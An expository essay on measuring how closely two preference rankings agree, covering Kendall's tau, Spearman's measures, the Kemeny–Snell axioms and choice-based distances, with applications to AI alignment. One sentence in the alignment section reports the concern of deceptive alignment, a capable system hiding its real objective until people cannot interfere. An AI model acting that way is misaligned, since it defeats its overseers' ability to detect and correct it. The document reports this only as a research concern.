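# Measuring how far agents agree in their rankings of outcomes

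## What it means to compare two rankings of outcomes

Two agents may agree on every comparison between two outcomes, on none, or on only some. Economists, voting theorists and computer scientists have proposed many ways to measure how far apart two rankings are when they agree only in part. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, mention some of the uses. An experimenter may want to know how widely preferences vary within a group of subjects. One can also find the more altruistic of two people by measuring how far each person's preferences are from those of a perfectly altruistic person. In AI research, the question arises when a person gives a machine a task and it matters how closely the machine's ranking of the possible outcomes matches the person's.

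### Outcomes, rankings and utilities

An *outcome* is a way things could turn out, described fully enough to cover everything the agents care about. If two people planning a holiday care only about the city and the weather, "Cardiff in the rain" is an outcome, but "Cardiff" is not, because it leaves out the weather.

A *ranking* is an agent's preference relation over outcomes, such as "Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam". It is defined by a single comparison, "at least as good as". An agent prefers x to y if they find x at least as good as y but not y at least as good as x, and is *indifferent* between them if they find each at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions that theorists usually impose. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Transitivity requires that an agent who finds x at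 least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z.

Some pairs seem to escape completeness. Two outcomes are *incomparable* for an agent who finds neither one better and does not find them equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses, is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. But if the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to beat the musical one, and it does not seem to. So a small improvement breaks indifference and leaves incomparability standing. (Usage is unsettled: many philosophers call such pairs "incommensurable", and some keep "incomparable" for a stricter notion.)

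Suppose an agent, Ann, ranks five outcomes a, b, c, d and e from best to worst, with no ties and no gaps. We can't tell from her order alone how much she prefers a to b. For that we need *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes, such as a coin toss that gives a on heads and e on tails. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed comparing each outcome between the best and the worst with a lottery over those two, and asking what chance of the best would make the lottery exactly as good to the agent as that outcome. Suppose Ann finds b exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of a and a 1/4 chance of e. If we assign 1 to a and 0 to e, then b gets 3/4. Suppose the same method gives 1/2 for c and 1/4 for d. These numbers are a *utility function* for Ann, which means that if we rank lotteries by the expected value of these numbers, we get the same ranking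 as hers.

Numbers that only put outcomes in the right order are not enough to rank lotteries by their averages. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory gives an example with four outcomes numbered 0, 2, 4 and 5. An even chance of 2 or 4 averages 3, so it ranks above an even chance of 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the second lottery now averages 5 and ranks above the first.

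Even a proper utility function is partly arbitrary, because preferences determine it only up to a shift and a positive rescaling. Multiplying Ann's numbers by four and adding one gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, which represent exactly the same preferences. Utility numbers also can't be compared between people. Two travellers may agree about every lottery over three cities even though one finds a holiday in Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it "the best of a bad lot", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it.

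A *metric* is a distance that is the same in both directions, is never shortened by a detour (the triangle inequality), and is zero only between a thing and itself. Straight-line distance between points on a map is a metric. A *pseudometric* is the same except that different things can also be at distance zero. The difference in altitude between towns is a pseudometric, because two different towns can have the same altitude.

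### Between identical and reversed

Five outcomes can be ranked in 120 different orders without ties. One of these is Ann's own ranking and another reverses it, so their agreement with hers is obvious, but it is harder to say how far the other 118 agree with it. Game theory has the same problem. Players are plainly aligned when their payoffs always match and plainly not aligned when their payoffs always sum to a constant. A forum post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, acknowledges that these limiting cases leave it unclear how to define alignment for an arbitrary game.

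Among the 118, Bob ranks b, a, c, d, e, which is Ann's order with the top two swapped, and Cal ranks a, b, c, e, d, which is Ann's order with the bottom two swapped. Each disagrees with Ann about exactly one pair out of ten, so a plain count of reversed pairs (the basis of Kendall's tau, the usual statistic for comparing rankings) puts them equally close to her. But if all five outcomes are available, Cal picks a, as Ann would, while Bob picks b. Nishimura and Ok use a five-outcome case of this kind to argue that the count misses something economists care about. They add that preferences can differ in several respects and that no single distance can be sensitive to all of them. Anyone measuring overlap therefore has to decide first which kinds of difference the measure should reflect.

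Anyone designing a measure of agreement must decide how much each pair of outcomes counts. The measure can weight all pairs equally, or give more weight to pairs near the top of the rankings or to pairs that are likely to come up as real choices. If the only choice that will ever come up is between d and e, then Bob agrees with Ann on the one pair that matters, and Cal's agreement with her on the other nine makes no difference to her.

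We must also decide whether to count strength of preference. Suppose Dee ranks the five outcomes exactly as Ann does, but places b only a tenth of the way from e to a in value. Now suppose each can choose between b for certain and a coin toss between a and e. The toss is worth 1/2 to both. Ann, who values b at 3/4, takes b, and Dee, who values it at 1/10, takes the toss. The distance between them is zero if we compare only the order of the five outcomes, but not if we include lotteries. So whether two agents have identical or opposite preferences depends on what we ask them to rank. For example, an agent who ranks e first and a last, but places b nine tenths of the way from a to e in value, will also take b over the toss, and so agrees with Ann on that choice.

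An agent may not have ranked every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that a person choosing among five objects who knows which one is best has no need to rank the other four. If such a person shares Ann's favourite, a, they agree on the four pairs that include a, and the other six pairs cannot be compared. That could count as perfect agreement (four out of four), as weak agreement (four out of ten), or as seven out of ten if each missing judgement earns half a point. I see no neutral way to choose, because the right score depends on whether the gaps reflect a lack of thought, a lack of data or real incomparability.

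A measure built to predict how often two agents would choose differently may not predict how much one of them would lose by letting the other choose. Suppose Ann's utilities were instead 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0, so that e is a disaster and the rest are nearly alike. If Bob chooses from all five, she loses 0.01. If Cal chooses, she loses nothing unless only d and e remain, in which case she loses 0.97. Cal would choose differently from Ann less often than Bob would, but she has more reason to worry about the one case where Cal does.

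### Three things "aligned" can mean

A claim of alignment must specify what is aligned and what it is aligned with. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that AI researchers specify these in at least three ways. Some compare the goals of a future, very capable system with goals that do not involve taking control from people, some compare a system's measurable behaviour with its developers' intentions, and some compare a deployed system, in its social setting, with an outside moral standard. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that the claim must also specify for whom the system is aligned and to what degree.

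Comparing rankings requires distinguishing similar rankings from helpful conduct and good results. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses "alignment" to mean similar rankings, so a machine is aligned with its user to the extent that their preferences agree. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition is closer to conduct. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a practical reason for looking at conduct. Scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals, if any, present systems have, so most current work is only about whether a system behaves as intended.

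An agent's conduct can be a poor guide to how it ranks outcomes. Sourbut and colleagues describe a self-driving car that takes the wrong road because it cannot calculate the best one, though its preferences may match the passenger's perfectly. An agent can also behave well when its ranking differs from other people's. Jha and colleagues describe the worry about deceptive alignment, in which a capable system would hide its real objective until people could no longer interfere.

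Even when agents share people's preferences and act on them competently, those people can do worse on average than they could have. In another of Sourbut and colleagues' examples, two cars each choose between the Autobahn, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the Autobahn, each loses 3 to congestion, and if both choose the beachfront, each loses 2. Suppose each passenger's payoffs are the same as their car's. The Autobahn gives a higher payoff whatever the other car does, so two competent cars both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars had taken different roads, the average would have been 4.

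Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that bad results cannot by themselves show misalignment. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000, just as its users wished. If Transformers later did severe harm, judging the system by results would mean relabeling it as misaligned. This seems right to me as a point about measurement. Both rankings have to be fixed in advance, because otherwise any disappointing result can be mistaken for disagreement between them.

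A measure of overlap shows how similar two rankings are, but drawing conclusions about conduct or results from it requires further assumptions. People who work on alignment still want such a number because hardly any system will rank every outcome exactly as a given person does. A yes-or-no test of exact agreement would fail nearly all systems, so a developer could not use it to tell whether the last round of training had helped. A number can also be used in guarantees. Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much people lose by delegating to machines, and one term of that limit shrinks to zero as each machine's preferences approach its user's.

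### Tests for a measure

Sourbut and colleagues also set out conditions that a measure of alignment should meet, three of which apply to nearly every proposed measure. The distance between two agents should be zero only if their preferences are identical, and greatest only if their preferences are opposite. Writing the same preferences in another form should not change the distance.

A measure can easily fail these tests. One that records only whether two agents have the same favourite outcome puts Cal at distance zero from Ann, although they disagree about d and e, and puts Bob at the greatest possible distance from her over a single swapped pair. Even a metric can fail. The rule "zero if the rankings are the same, one if they differ" is a metric, but it puts all 119 other orders equally far from Ann's, so it fails the test about opposites and is useless for the cases in between.

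The requirement about rewriting rules out the obvious method of subtracting one agent's utilities from the other's. Ann's utilities can be written as 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0 or as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and subtracting one list from the other gives a gap of 4 at outcome a. Sourbut and colleagues avoid this by first converting every utility function to a standard form. Ann's two lists are then at distance zero, as they should be, because they describe the same preferences. Since the lists are different functions, the distance is only a pseudometric on utility functions.

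The distances that Nishimura and Ok propose compare the outcomes each agent might choose. They give zero between an agent who is indifferent among all outcomes and one who finds them all incomparable. Someone who only wants to predict choices may accept that, but it fails the test that only identical preferences should have a distance of zero. The tests for identical and opposite preferences also conflict when two agents are both indifferent among all outcomes. Their ranking is its own reverse, so their preferences are both identical and opposite, and the distance between them would have to be both zero and the maximum. Any measure therefore has to treat total indifference as an exception.

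## Counting the pairs on which two rankings disagree

The simplest way to compare two rankings without ties is to count the *reversed pairs*, meaning pairs of outcomes that the two agents rank in opposite orders. Statisticians call this number Kendall's distance, after Maurice Kendall, but the idea is older. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, trace it to the mathematician Gabriel Cramer in 1750 and list more than half a dozen names for it.

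### Kendall's distance and tau

With n outcomes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so Ann's five outcomes make ten. If K of the pairs are reversed, *Kendall's tau* is the share of pairs ranked alike minus the share reversed:

tau = 1 − 4K / (n(n − 1))

Kendall proposed tau in 1938, according to *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (2015). It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Bob and Cal each reverse one of Ann's ten pairs, so each has a tau of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with Ann. The probability that two agents rank a randomly drawn pair of outcomes the same way is (1 + tau)/2, which is 0.9 for Ann and Bob.

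K is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring outcomes that turns one ranking into the other. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of only that pair, so a swap can remove at most one reversed pair. As long as any reversed pair is left, some two neighbours must be in the wrong order, and swapping them removes one. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, point out that bubble sort, a standard way of putting a list in order, makes exactly these swaps.

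### Spearman's footrule and rho

Charles Spearman, a psychologist, looked at how far each outcome moves instead of at pairs. Let r(x) be the place of outcome x in one ranking and s(x) its place in the other. *Spearman's footrule*, which Sen and colleagues (2011) date to 1906, adds up the moves:

F = sum over all x of |r(x) − s(x)|

*Spearman's rho* uses the squares of the moves. If S is the sum of (r(x) − s(x))² over all outcomes, then

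rho = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1))

Rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two lists of places, and like tau it runs from 1 to −1. Bob ranks two outcomes one place away from where Ann ranks them, so F and S are both 2 and rho is 0.9.

The footrule is a metric, but S is not. Going from a, b, c to b, a, c gives an S of 2, and going on from there to b, c, a gives another 2, but S for the whole trip is 6. A detour makes the trip shorter, which the triangle inequality forbids. (Taking the square root of S repairs this.)

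The footrule has a different weakness. It fails the test that only opposite preferences should be at the greatest distance. Reversing Ann's ranking gives a footrule of 12, the most that five outcomes allow, but the ranking c, d, e, a, b also scores 12, even though it agrees with Ann's on four of the ten pairs. *A new inequality related to the Diaconis-Graham inequalities* (Hadjicostas and Monico, 2015) gives the exact condition for reaching the maximum, which 20 of the 120 possible orders of five outcomes meet. Kendall's distance reaches its maximum, and rho reaches −1, only at the exact reverse.

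The footrule and Kendall's distance can't drift far apart. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that

K ≤ F ≤ 2K

The upper limit on the footrule F is 2K because each reversed pair moves one of its outcomes up a place and the other down a place. F counts only each outcome's net movement, so it is less than 2K whenever an outcome is moved both up and down. This happens to the middle one of any three outcomes whose order is completely reversed. If there are no such triples, F is exactly 2K, as *Pattern-avoiding shallow permutations* (2024) notes.

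The lower limit is harder to prove. Diaconis and Graham proved the stronger result that F is at least K + T, where T is the smallest number of swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other when any two outcomes can be swapped, not just neighbours.

### Two rankings that change places

Even within a factor of two, the measures can give different results for which of two rankings is closer to a third. We can compare Ann's ranking (a, b, c, d, e) with two others, P (e, a, b, c, d) and Q (c, d, b, a, e).

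| Measure | P | Q | Closer to Ann's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs (K) | 4 | 5 | P |
| Kendall's tau | 0.2 | 0 | P |
| Footrule (F) | 8 | 8 | level |
| Sum of squared moves (S) | 20 | 18 | Q |
| Spearman's rho | 0 | 0.1 | Q |

In P, outcome e rises four places and each of the others drops one. In Q, a drops three places, b drops one, and c and d rise two each. The moves add up to 8 in both cases. Their squares add up to 20 for P (16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) and 18 for Q (9 + 1 + 4 + 4), because squaring gives more weight to one long move than to several short ones of the same total length.

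Q has one more reversed pair than P but no larger footrule, because the shifts in b's position partly cancel. In Q, c and d both move ahead of b, which pushes b down two places, but b moves ahead of a, which brings it back up one, so b is in three reversed pairs but ends only one place from where it started.

Rho also counts reversed pairs, but it weights each pair by its gap, the number of places separating the two outcomes in Ann's ranking. A reversed pair made up of Ann's best and worst outcomes therefore counts four times as much as a reversed pair of neighbours. S is always twice the sum of these gaps. P reverses e with d, c, b and a, which are one, two, three and four places away, for a total of 10. Q's five reversed pairs have gaps of 1, 2, 3, 1 and 2, for a total of 9.

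That seems sensible if e is a disaster, because someone choosing from all five outcomes by ranking P would pick e, Ann's worst, while someone using Q would pick c. But if e is never an option, P is the same as Ann's ranking, and Q reverses five of the six remaining pairs. Whether tau or rho better matches Ann's concerns depends on how bad e is and how often it is available, and the rankings contain neither fact.

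### The Kemeny–Snell axioms

One might hope to choose between the measures by argument instead, by writing down what any reasonable distance must satisfy and seeing what is left. The mathematician John Kemeny tried this in 1959. The proof appeared in 1962 in Kemeny and Snell's *Mathematical Models in the Social Sciences*, a book that MIT Press reissued in 1978. There were five conditions:

- The distance is a metric.
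- *Betweenness*: if one ranking lies between two others, the distances from it to each of them add up exactly to the distance between those two.
- *Neutrality*: renaming the outcomes makes no difference.
- *Reducibility*: if two rankings begin or end with the same outcomes in the same order, deleting those outcomes makes no difference.
- The smallest distance above zero is 1.

Only one distance meets all five conditions. For rankings without ties, it is the number of reversed pairs, up to a choice of unit. Kemeny also allowed ties, and a tie between a and b is halfway between preferring a and preferring b. Moving from a preference to a tie adds 1 to the distance, so a full reversal adds 2. Kemeny's original distance is therefore twice the number of reversals when there are no ties, as Nishimura and Ok mention.

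A ranking lies "between" two others if it agrees with at least one of them on every pair. For example, b, a, c lies between a, b, c and b, c, a because it differs from a, b, c only in ranking b above a, as b, c, a also does. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (2026) uses this notion to describe rankings partway between two others in a model of deliberation.

Most of the work in the proof falls to betweenness. Can and Storcken's version of the main step takes three neighbouring outcomes x, y, z and reverses them to z, y, x. There are two shortest ways to do this by swapping neighbours:

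- Swap the upper two, then the lower two, then the upper two: y, x, z, then y, z, x, then z, y, x.
- Swap the lower two, then the upper two, then the lower two: x, z, y, then z, x, y, then z, y, x.

By neutrality, the distance between two rankings that differ by one swap of neighbours can depend only on where in the ranking the swap happens. Let this distance be u for an upper swap and v for a lower swap. Every ranking on either route lies between the start and the finish, so by betweenness the distances along each route must add up to the distance from start to finish. Therefore 2u + v = u + 2v, and so u = v. Repeating the argument down the ranking shows that the distance is the same for every swap of neighbours. By betweenness, the distance between any two rankings is then the number of swaps needed, which is K.

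Dropping reducibility would not let disagreements at the top count more than disagreements at the bottom, even though it looks like the condition that prevents this. The other four conditions already imply reducibility. Farnoud and colleagues proved this for rankings without ties and conjectured that it also holds with ties, which Can and Storcken then proved.

### Which axiom to refuse

Anyone who prefers the footrule has to give up betweenness. Turning x, y, z into z, y, x takes three swaps of neighbours, each with a footrule of 2. These add up to 6, but the footrule between the first and last rankings is only 4. The footrule meets the other conditions once we halve it to get the right unit.

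The case for betweenness is that an intermediate ranking is a compromise. Bhattacharya and Gravel, who study distances with this property, describe it as requiring the distance to add up along a plausible notion of compromise between preferences. Suppose Ann and a friend disagree about several pairs and settle on a ranking that sides with each of them on some of those pairs. It is natural to think that their concessions add up to the original disagreement.

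But betweenness also treats every reversed pair as a separate disagreement, adding the same amount to the distance whatever else the two agents disagree about. Someone might object that although P reverses four of Ann's pairs, all four involve e and may come from a single difference of opinion about how good e is. We could instead measure distance by the smallest number of outcomes we would have to move in Ann's ranking to produce the other ranking, which is one for P and two for Q. This is also a valid distance, but it violates betweenness. The axiom therefore seems most convincing when each pair stands for a separate choice that might arise, and least convincing when many reversed pairs have one cause.

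Farnoud and colleagues weaken betweenness. They require only that when two rankings differ on more than one pair, there is at least one other ranking between them whose distances to the two add up to the distance between them. Even with neutrality, the amount a swap adds to the distance can then depend on its position, so a distance can give more weight to the top of the ranking.

If we drop neutrality, we can give different pairs different weights. *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (Aveni, Crippa and Principi, 2024) shows that, for rankings without ties, betweenness alone implies that the distance is a sum over the reversed pairs, with one fixed weight for each pair. So we could count every pair that includes a disastrous outcome twice. But a pair has the same weight wherever it is ranked. If we give the pair a and b a weight of 3 and every other pair a weight of 1, Bob is three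 times as far from Ann as Cal is, which may be what we want. Two people who both put a and b at the bottom and differ only about their order are then also at distance 3.

Rejecting neutrality is reasonable when we know something about the outcomes beyond how the two agents rank them. In an election, doing so would look like favouritism towards some candidates. But if the outcomes are possible futures and one is a catastrophe, it is harder to see why they should all count alike.

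The uniqueness proof shows that we must accept Kendall's distance if we accept the axioms, but not that it is the right distance. *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation* starts from different axioms and also proves that only one distance satisfies them.

### The list of outcomes

All of these measures depend on which outcomes are on the list, which the axioms take as given. If the list had contained only a and b, Ann and Bob would have disagreed on the only pair, and tau would have been −1. Adding c, d and e, which they rank identically, raises tau to 0.8. Adding another 15 outcomes that both put at the bottom in the same order raises it to 0.99, because only one of the 190 pairs is reversed. Kendall's distance stays at 1 throughout, as reducibility requires. Tau rises because it depends on the share of pairs that are reversed, so anyone who wants to report high agreement can add outcomes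 whose ranking nobody disputes.

Kendall's distance is also unreliable if we split an outcome whose ranking the agents dispute. We can always describe an outcome in more detail than the agents care about. Suppose e is a holiday in Amsterdam, and we split it into e1, where the hotel room has an odd number, and e2, where it has an even number. Ann and the holders of rankings P and Q don't care about room numbers, so they are all indifferent between e1 and e2, and their preferences haven't changed.

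There are now six outcomes and 15 pairs. Ranking P puts both versions of e above a, b, c and d, so it reverses eight pairs instead of four. Q agrees with Ann that e is worst, so it still reverses five. If we count the shared indifference between e1 and e2 as one more agreement, tau comes out as follows:

| List of outcomes | Tau for P | Tau for Q |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| e split in two | −0.07 | 0.33 |
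| a split in two | 0.33 | −0.07 |

Splitting e makes Q closer to Ann's ranking. Splitting a instead makes P clearly closer, because a is in three of Q's reversed pairs but only one of P's. Splitting e also changes the footrule from 8 for each ranking to 16 for P and 8 for Q, if tied outcomes share the average of the places they fill.

This is a smaller problem in an election, since the ballot fixes the list of candidates before anyone measures agreement. Outcomes in general have no such list, so someone has to decide whether to count "Amsterdam" as one item, two, or a thousand, and the agents' preferences don't determine which.

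Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, consider a version of Kendall's distance in which each outcome has a weight and each reversed pair counts as the product of its two weights. They prove that splitting an outcome into w equal parts has the same effect on the number of reversed pairs as giving it a weight of w. A plain count on one list of outcomes is therefore a weighted count on another, so whoever draws up the list is in effect choosing the weights.

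In their work on search engines, they also suggest that swapping two nearly identical results should add very little to the total, so they scale each reversed pair by how different its two members are. This helps when people disagree about the order of the copies, but it doesn't help with P, because e1 and e2 are both very different from a, and reversing each of them with a still counts in full. Giving e1 and e2 a weight of one half each would bring P's total back to 4, but we can't know that one half is the right weight unless we have already decided that Amsterdam is one outcome.

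## Weighting disagreements by their effect on choice

For an economist, a ranking matters mainly because it determines what someone will choose from a *menu*, the set of outcomes available on one occasion. Five outcomes make 26 menus of two or more. Ann and Bob disagree only about the order of a and b, their top two, so they choose differently from the eight menus that contain both. Ann and Cal disagree only about the order of d and e, their bottom two, so they choose differently only from the menu of d and e, because every other menu includes an outcome they both prefer. Yet counting pairs puts Bob and Cal equally close to Ann, at a Kemeny–Snell distance of 2.

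Nishimura and Ok object that counting reversed pairs ignores whether a disagreement affects choice. Their example is the 2020 US presidential election. Two voters who rank the two main tickets first, and disagree only about which of them is better, vote for different tickets. Two Trump supporters who disagree only about the order of the two minor tickets vote for the same one. Each case involves one reversed pair, so the count treats the voters as equally far apart in both.

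### The top-difference measure

Nishimura and Ok instead count, on every menu, the outcomes that are best for one agent but not for the other. The *top-difference measure* is the total of these counts. If neither ranking has ties or gaps, each agent has exactly one best outcome on every menu, so a menu adds 0 when the agents choose the same outcome and 2 when they don't. Bob is therefore at distance 16 from Ann, and Cal is at distance 2. The largest distance between two strict rankings of five outcomes is 52. Only exactly opposite rankings are this far apart, because the agents then choose differently from all 26 menus.

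Listing the menus soon becomes impractical, since twenty outcomes make more than a million of them, but there is a shortcut for strict rankings. Let s(x) be the number of outcomes that both agents rank below x. Both agents choose x from a set exactly when everything else in the set is among those s(x) outcomes. There are 2^s(x) such sets, including the one that contains only x. Adding these numbers up gives the number of sets on which the agents agree, out of 2^n − 1 sets in all, so the distance is

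D = 2 × (2^n − 1 − sum over all x of 2^s(x))

For Ann and Bob, s is 3 for a, 3 for b, 2 for c, 1 for d and 0 for e. The sum is 8 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 23, and D is 2 × (31 − 23) = 16.

The table adds the rankings P and Q from the comparison of tau and rho, and Eli, who agrees with Ann about a and b but reverses her order of the other three outcomes.

| Compared with Ann (a, b, c, d, e) | Reversed pairs | Menus with different choices | Top-difference |
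|---|---|---|---|
| Bob (b, a, c, d, e) | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Cal (a, b, c, e, d) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Eli (a, b, e, d, c) | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| P (e, a, b, c, d) | 4 | 15 | 30 |
| Q (c, d, b, a, e) | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Exact opposite (e, d, c, b, a) | 10 | 26 | 52 |

Eli reverses three times as many pairs as Bob but is half as far from Ann. P is closer to Ann than Q is, even though someone using P picks Ann's worst outcome on all fifteen of the menus where they differ. The measure depends only on how often two agents choose differently, so it ignores how much worse a different choice is. Suppose Ann's utilities are again 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0, and someone else chooses for her once from each of the 26 menus. She would lose 0.08 in total if Bob chose and 0.97 if Cal chose, even though Cal is closer to her than Bob is.

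### What the axioms assume

Nishimura and Ok show that the top-difference measure is the only one that meets four axioms. The axioms concern changes in which a person adds or drops a single judgement that one outcome is better than another.

- If a series of small changes leads directly from one set of preferences to another, the distances along the way add up to the whole distance.
- Suppose someone thinks every other outcome is better than a and b, and makes no other judgements. Adding the judgement that a is better than b is a move of 1, whichever outcomes a and b are.
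- The size of any other small change is proportional to the number of menus on which it alters what counts as best.
- Two people with the same strict preferences are at distance zero, even if one is indifferent where the other finds the outcomes incomparable.

Without the second axiom, each outcome can have its own weight, and a disagreement on a menu counts for the combined weight of the two outcomes chosen. Bob is still farther from Ann than Cal is, unless d and e together weigh at least eight times as much as a and b together.

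The result depends mostly on the third axiom, under which every menu counts equally. Anyone who thinks some menus matter more than others can reject that axiom. The proof relies on equal counting but gives no independent reason for it.

The first axiom resembles Kemeny and Snell's betweenness condition, but "directly" is a stricter requirement. Suppose there are only three outcomes and we reverse the ranking a, b, c to c, b, a. The choice changes on all four menus. If we swap the lower two outcomes, then the upper two, then the lower two again, the steps change one, two and one choices, for a total of four. If we start with the upper two instead, the steps change two, one and two choices, for a total of five, because the choice from the menu of all three outcomes changes twice, from a to b and then from b to c. So the second route is not direct, although every ranking on it is "between" the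 first and the last in Kemeny and Snell's sense. Baldiga and Green (2010) prove in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences* that there is always a route on which no menu's choice changes twice. Bubble sort finds one if it works from the bottom of the list upwards.

The longer route also shows why we can't represent rankings as points in Euclidean space with the right distances between them. Its four rankings are, in order, (a, b, c), (b, a, c), (b, c, a) and (c, b, a). The first and third differ on three menus, exactly the sum of the two steps between them, so the first three points would have to lie on a straight line. The same is true of the last three. All four points would then lie on one line, with the ends five apart, but the first and last rankings differ on only four menus.

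Nishimura and Ok proved that when rankings may have gaps, they can't be represented as points in Euclidean space whose straight-line distances equal the top-difference. Aveni and colleagues extended the result to strict rankings and to a wider family of distances that includes Kendall's. Least squares and other methods that rely on Euclidean geometry therefore can't be applied directly to these distances, but they can be applied to their square roots. If we write each ranking as a list of zeros and ones that records whether each outcome is best on each menu, the squared straight-line distance between two such lists equals the top-difference.

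### Weighting positions

A simpler way to give the top of a ranking more influence still counts swaps of neighbours but gives some swaps more weight than others. Farnoud and colleagues motivate this with a list of the world's ten best cities to live in. Swapping the first two, Melbourne and Vienna, changes the winner, while a reader may take some time to notice a swap of Toronto and Calgary, which are fourth and fifth. They also mention search results, where the first link gets far more clicks than the second, but the differences further down are much smaller.

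In a *weighted Kendall distance*, each position has its own weight for a swap, and the distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of any series of swaps that turns one into the other. *Novel Distance Measures for Vote Aggregation* (2012) proves that weighted Kendall distances are exactly those that satisfy Farnoud and colleagues' weaker version of the Kemeny–Snell axioms. In *Weighted distances between preferences* (2014), Burak Can also characterises a class of distances that depend on where disagreements occur, and finds that only the one based on the path with the smallest total weight is a metric that generalises Kemeny's.

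For strict rankings, the top-difference measure is a weighted Kendall distance. With five outcomes, the weights for swapping adjacent outcomes are 16, 8, 4 and 2, from the top pair to the bottom pair. Nishimura and Ok show that if the outcomes themselves have unequal weights, no set of position weights gives the same distances.

Swaps lower in a ranking can deserve more weight than swaps higher up. Farnoud and colleagues point out that readers of a list of a hundred cities may care about the best ten and the worst ten but not about places 41 to 60. Someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters might put the most weight on swaps at the bottom. A count of changed choices can't justify such weights if it treats all menus of the same size alike, because a swap lower down never changes more choices than a swap higher up.

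Some swap weights don't correspond to any way of weighting menus by size, even if they decrease down the ranking. Aveni and colleagues give a formula for converting between the two kinds of weight. For five outcomes, swap weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to counting all menus of two or three outcomes equally and ignoring larger ones. No menu weights produce swap weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0, though these might seem just as reasonable to someone who cares only about the top two places. If the two lower swaps have zero weight, menus of two and three outcomes must also have zero weight, so the second swap's weight has to come from the menu b, c, d, e. Three other menus of four contain both a and b, so the top swap would need at least three times the weight of the second.

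*The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) uses a related distance whose weights fall exponentially, on the grounds that swapping the top two universities may matter more than swapping those in places 99 and 100. A model from voting theory gives a reason for making the weights exponential. In *The Unavailable Candidate Model*, Lu and Boutilier (2010) imagine a hiring committee that ranks candidates before it knows who will accept an offer. Each candidate is unavailable with probability p, independently of the others. Swapping the candidates in places k and k + 1 changes the choice only if both are available and the k − 1 candidates above them are not, which has probability p^(k−1) × (1 − p)². Each step down the ranking therefore multiplies the weight by p. If p is 1/2, every set of available candidates is equally likely and the weight halves at each step, as in the top-difference measure.

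### Which menus come up

Baldiga and Green define the distance between two rankings as the probability that the agents would choose differently from a menu drawn at random, and they allow any distribution over menus. If every menu is a pair and all pairs are equally likely, the distance is the share of reversed pairs. If all menus are equally likely, it is the top-difference divided by its maximum. If all the outcomes are always available, it depends only on the agents' favourites.

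| Chance of a different choice from Ann's | Bob | Cal | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus always have two outcomes | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| All 26 menus equally likely | 31% | 4% | 15% |
| Menus always have all five outcomes | 100% | 0% | 0% |

So Bob is closer to Ann than Eli is if choices are always between two outcomes, but farther from her in the other two cases. In Lu and Boutilier's model, the order changes when p, the probability that an outcome is unavailable, is about 0.66. Above that, most menus are small and Bob is closer.

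Which outcomes are on the menus also matters. Suppose e is staying at home, which is always possible. Someone using P then always stays at home and never chooses as Ann would, while someone using Q chooses differently from Ann on ten of the fifteen menus that contain e. If e is never available, someone using P always chooses as Ann would, while someone using Q chooses differently on ten of the eleven remaining menus.

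Treating all menus as equally likely gives much more weight to disagreements near the top of the rankings, so it isn't a neutral assumption even when we know nothing about the menus. With twenty outcomes, the average menu has about ten of them on it. Swapping the top two then changes a quarter of all choices, while swapping the tenth and eleventh changes about one in 2,000. These weights are poorly suited to comparing two people who usually have only two or three options.

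The assumption also depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we again split e into two versions that differ only in the room number, at least one of them is in three quarters of all sets of outcomes, whereas e was in half before the split. The share of menus on which P leads to a different choice from Ann's rises from 58% to 79%, while Q's share falls from 77% to 70%. So the split makes Q closer to Ann than P is, as it did with tau.

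The distribution therefore has to come from facts about the situation. Lu and Boutilier suggest inferring it from data, having whoever combines the rankings estimate it, or asking the voters. Data seem best when the same kind of choice comes up often, as with search results or restaurant bookings. But a record of past menus is least informative about rare ones. If Ann has never had to choose between d and e alone, Cal's distance from her, calculated from the record, is zero, even though that is the one menu on which letting Cal choose could be a disaster. Estimates can't treat the availability of each outcome as independent, because some outcomes become unavailable together, as when a strike closes every airport in a country. Asking the agents gives them a reason to misreport. If Bob wants to seem suitable to choose for Ann, it helps him to claim that a and b are hardly ever available together.

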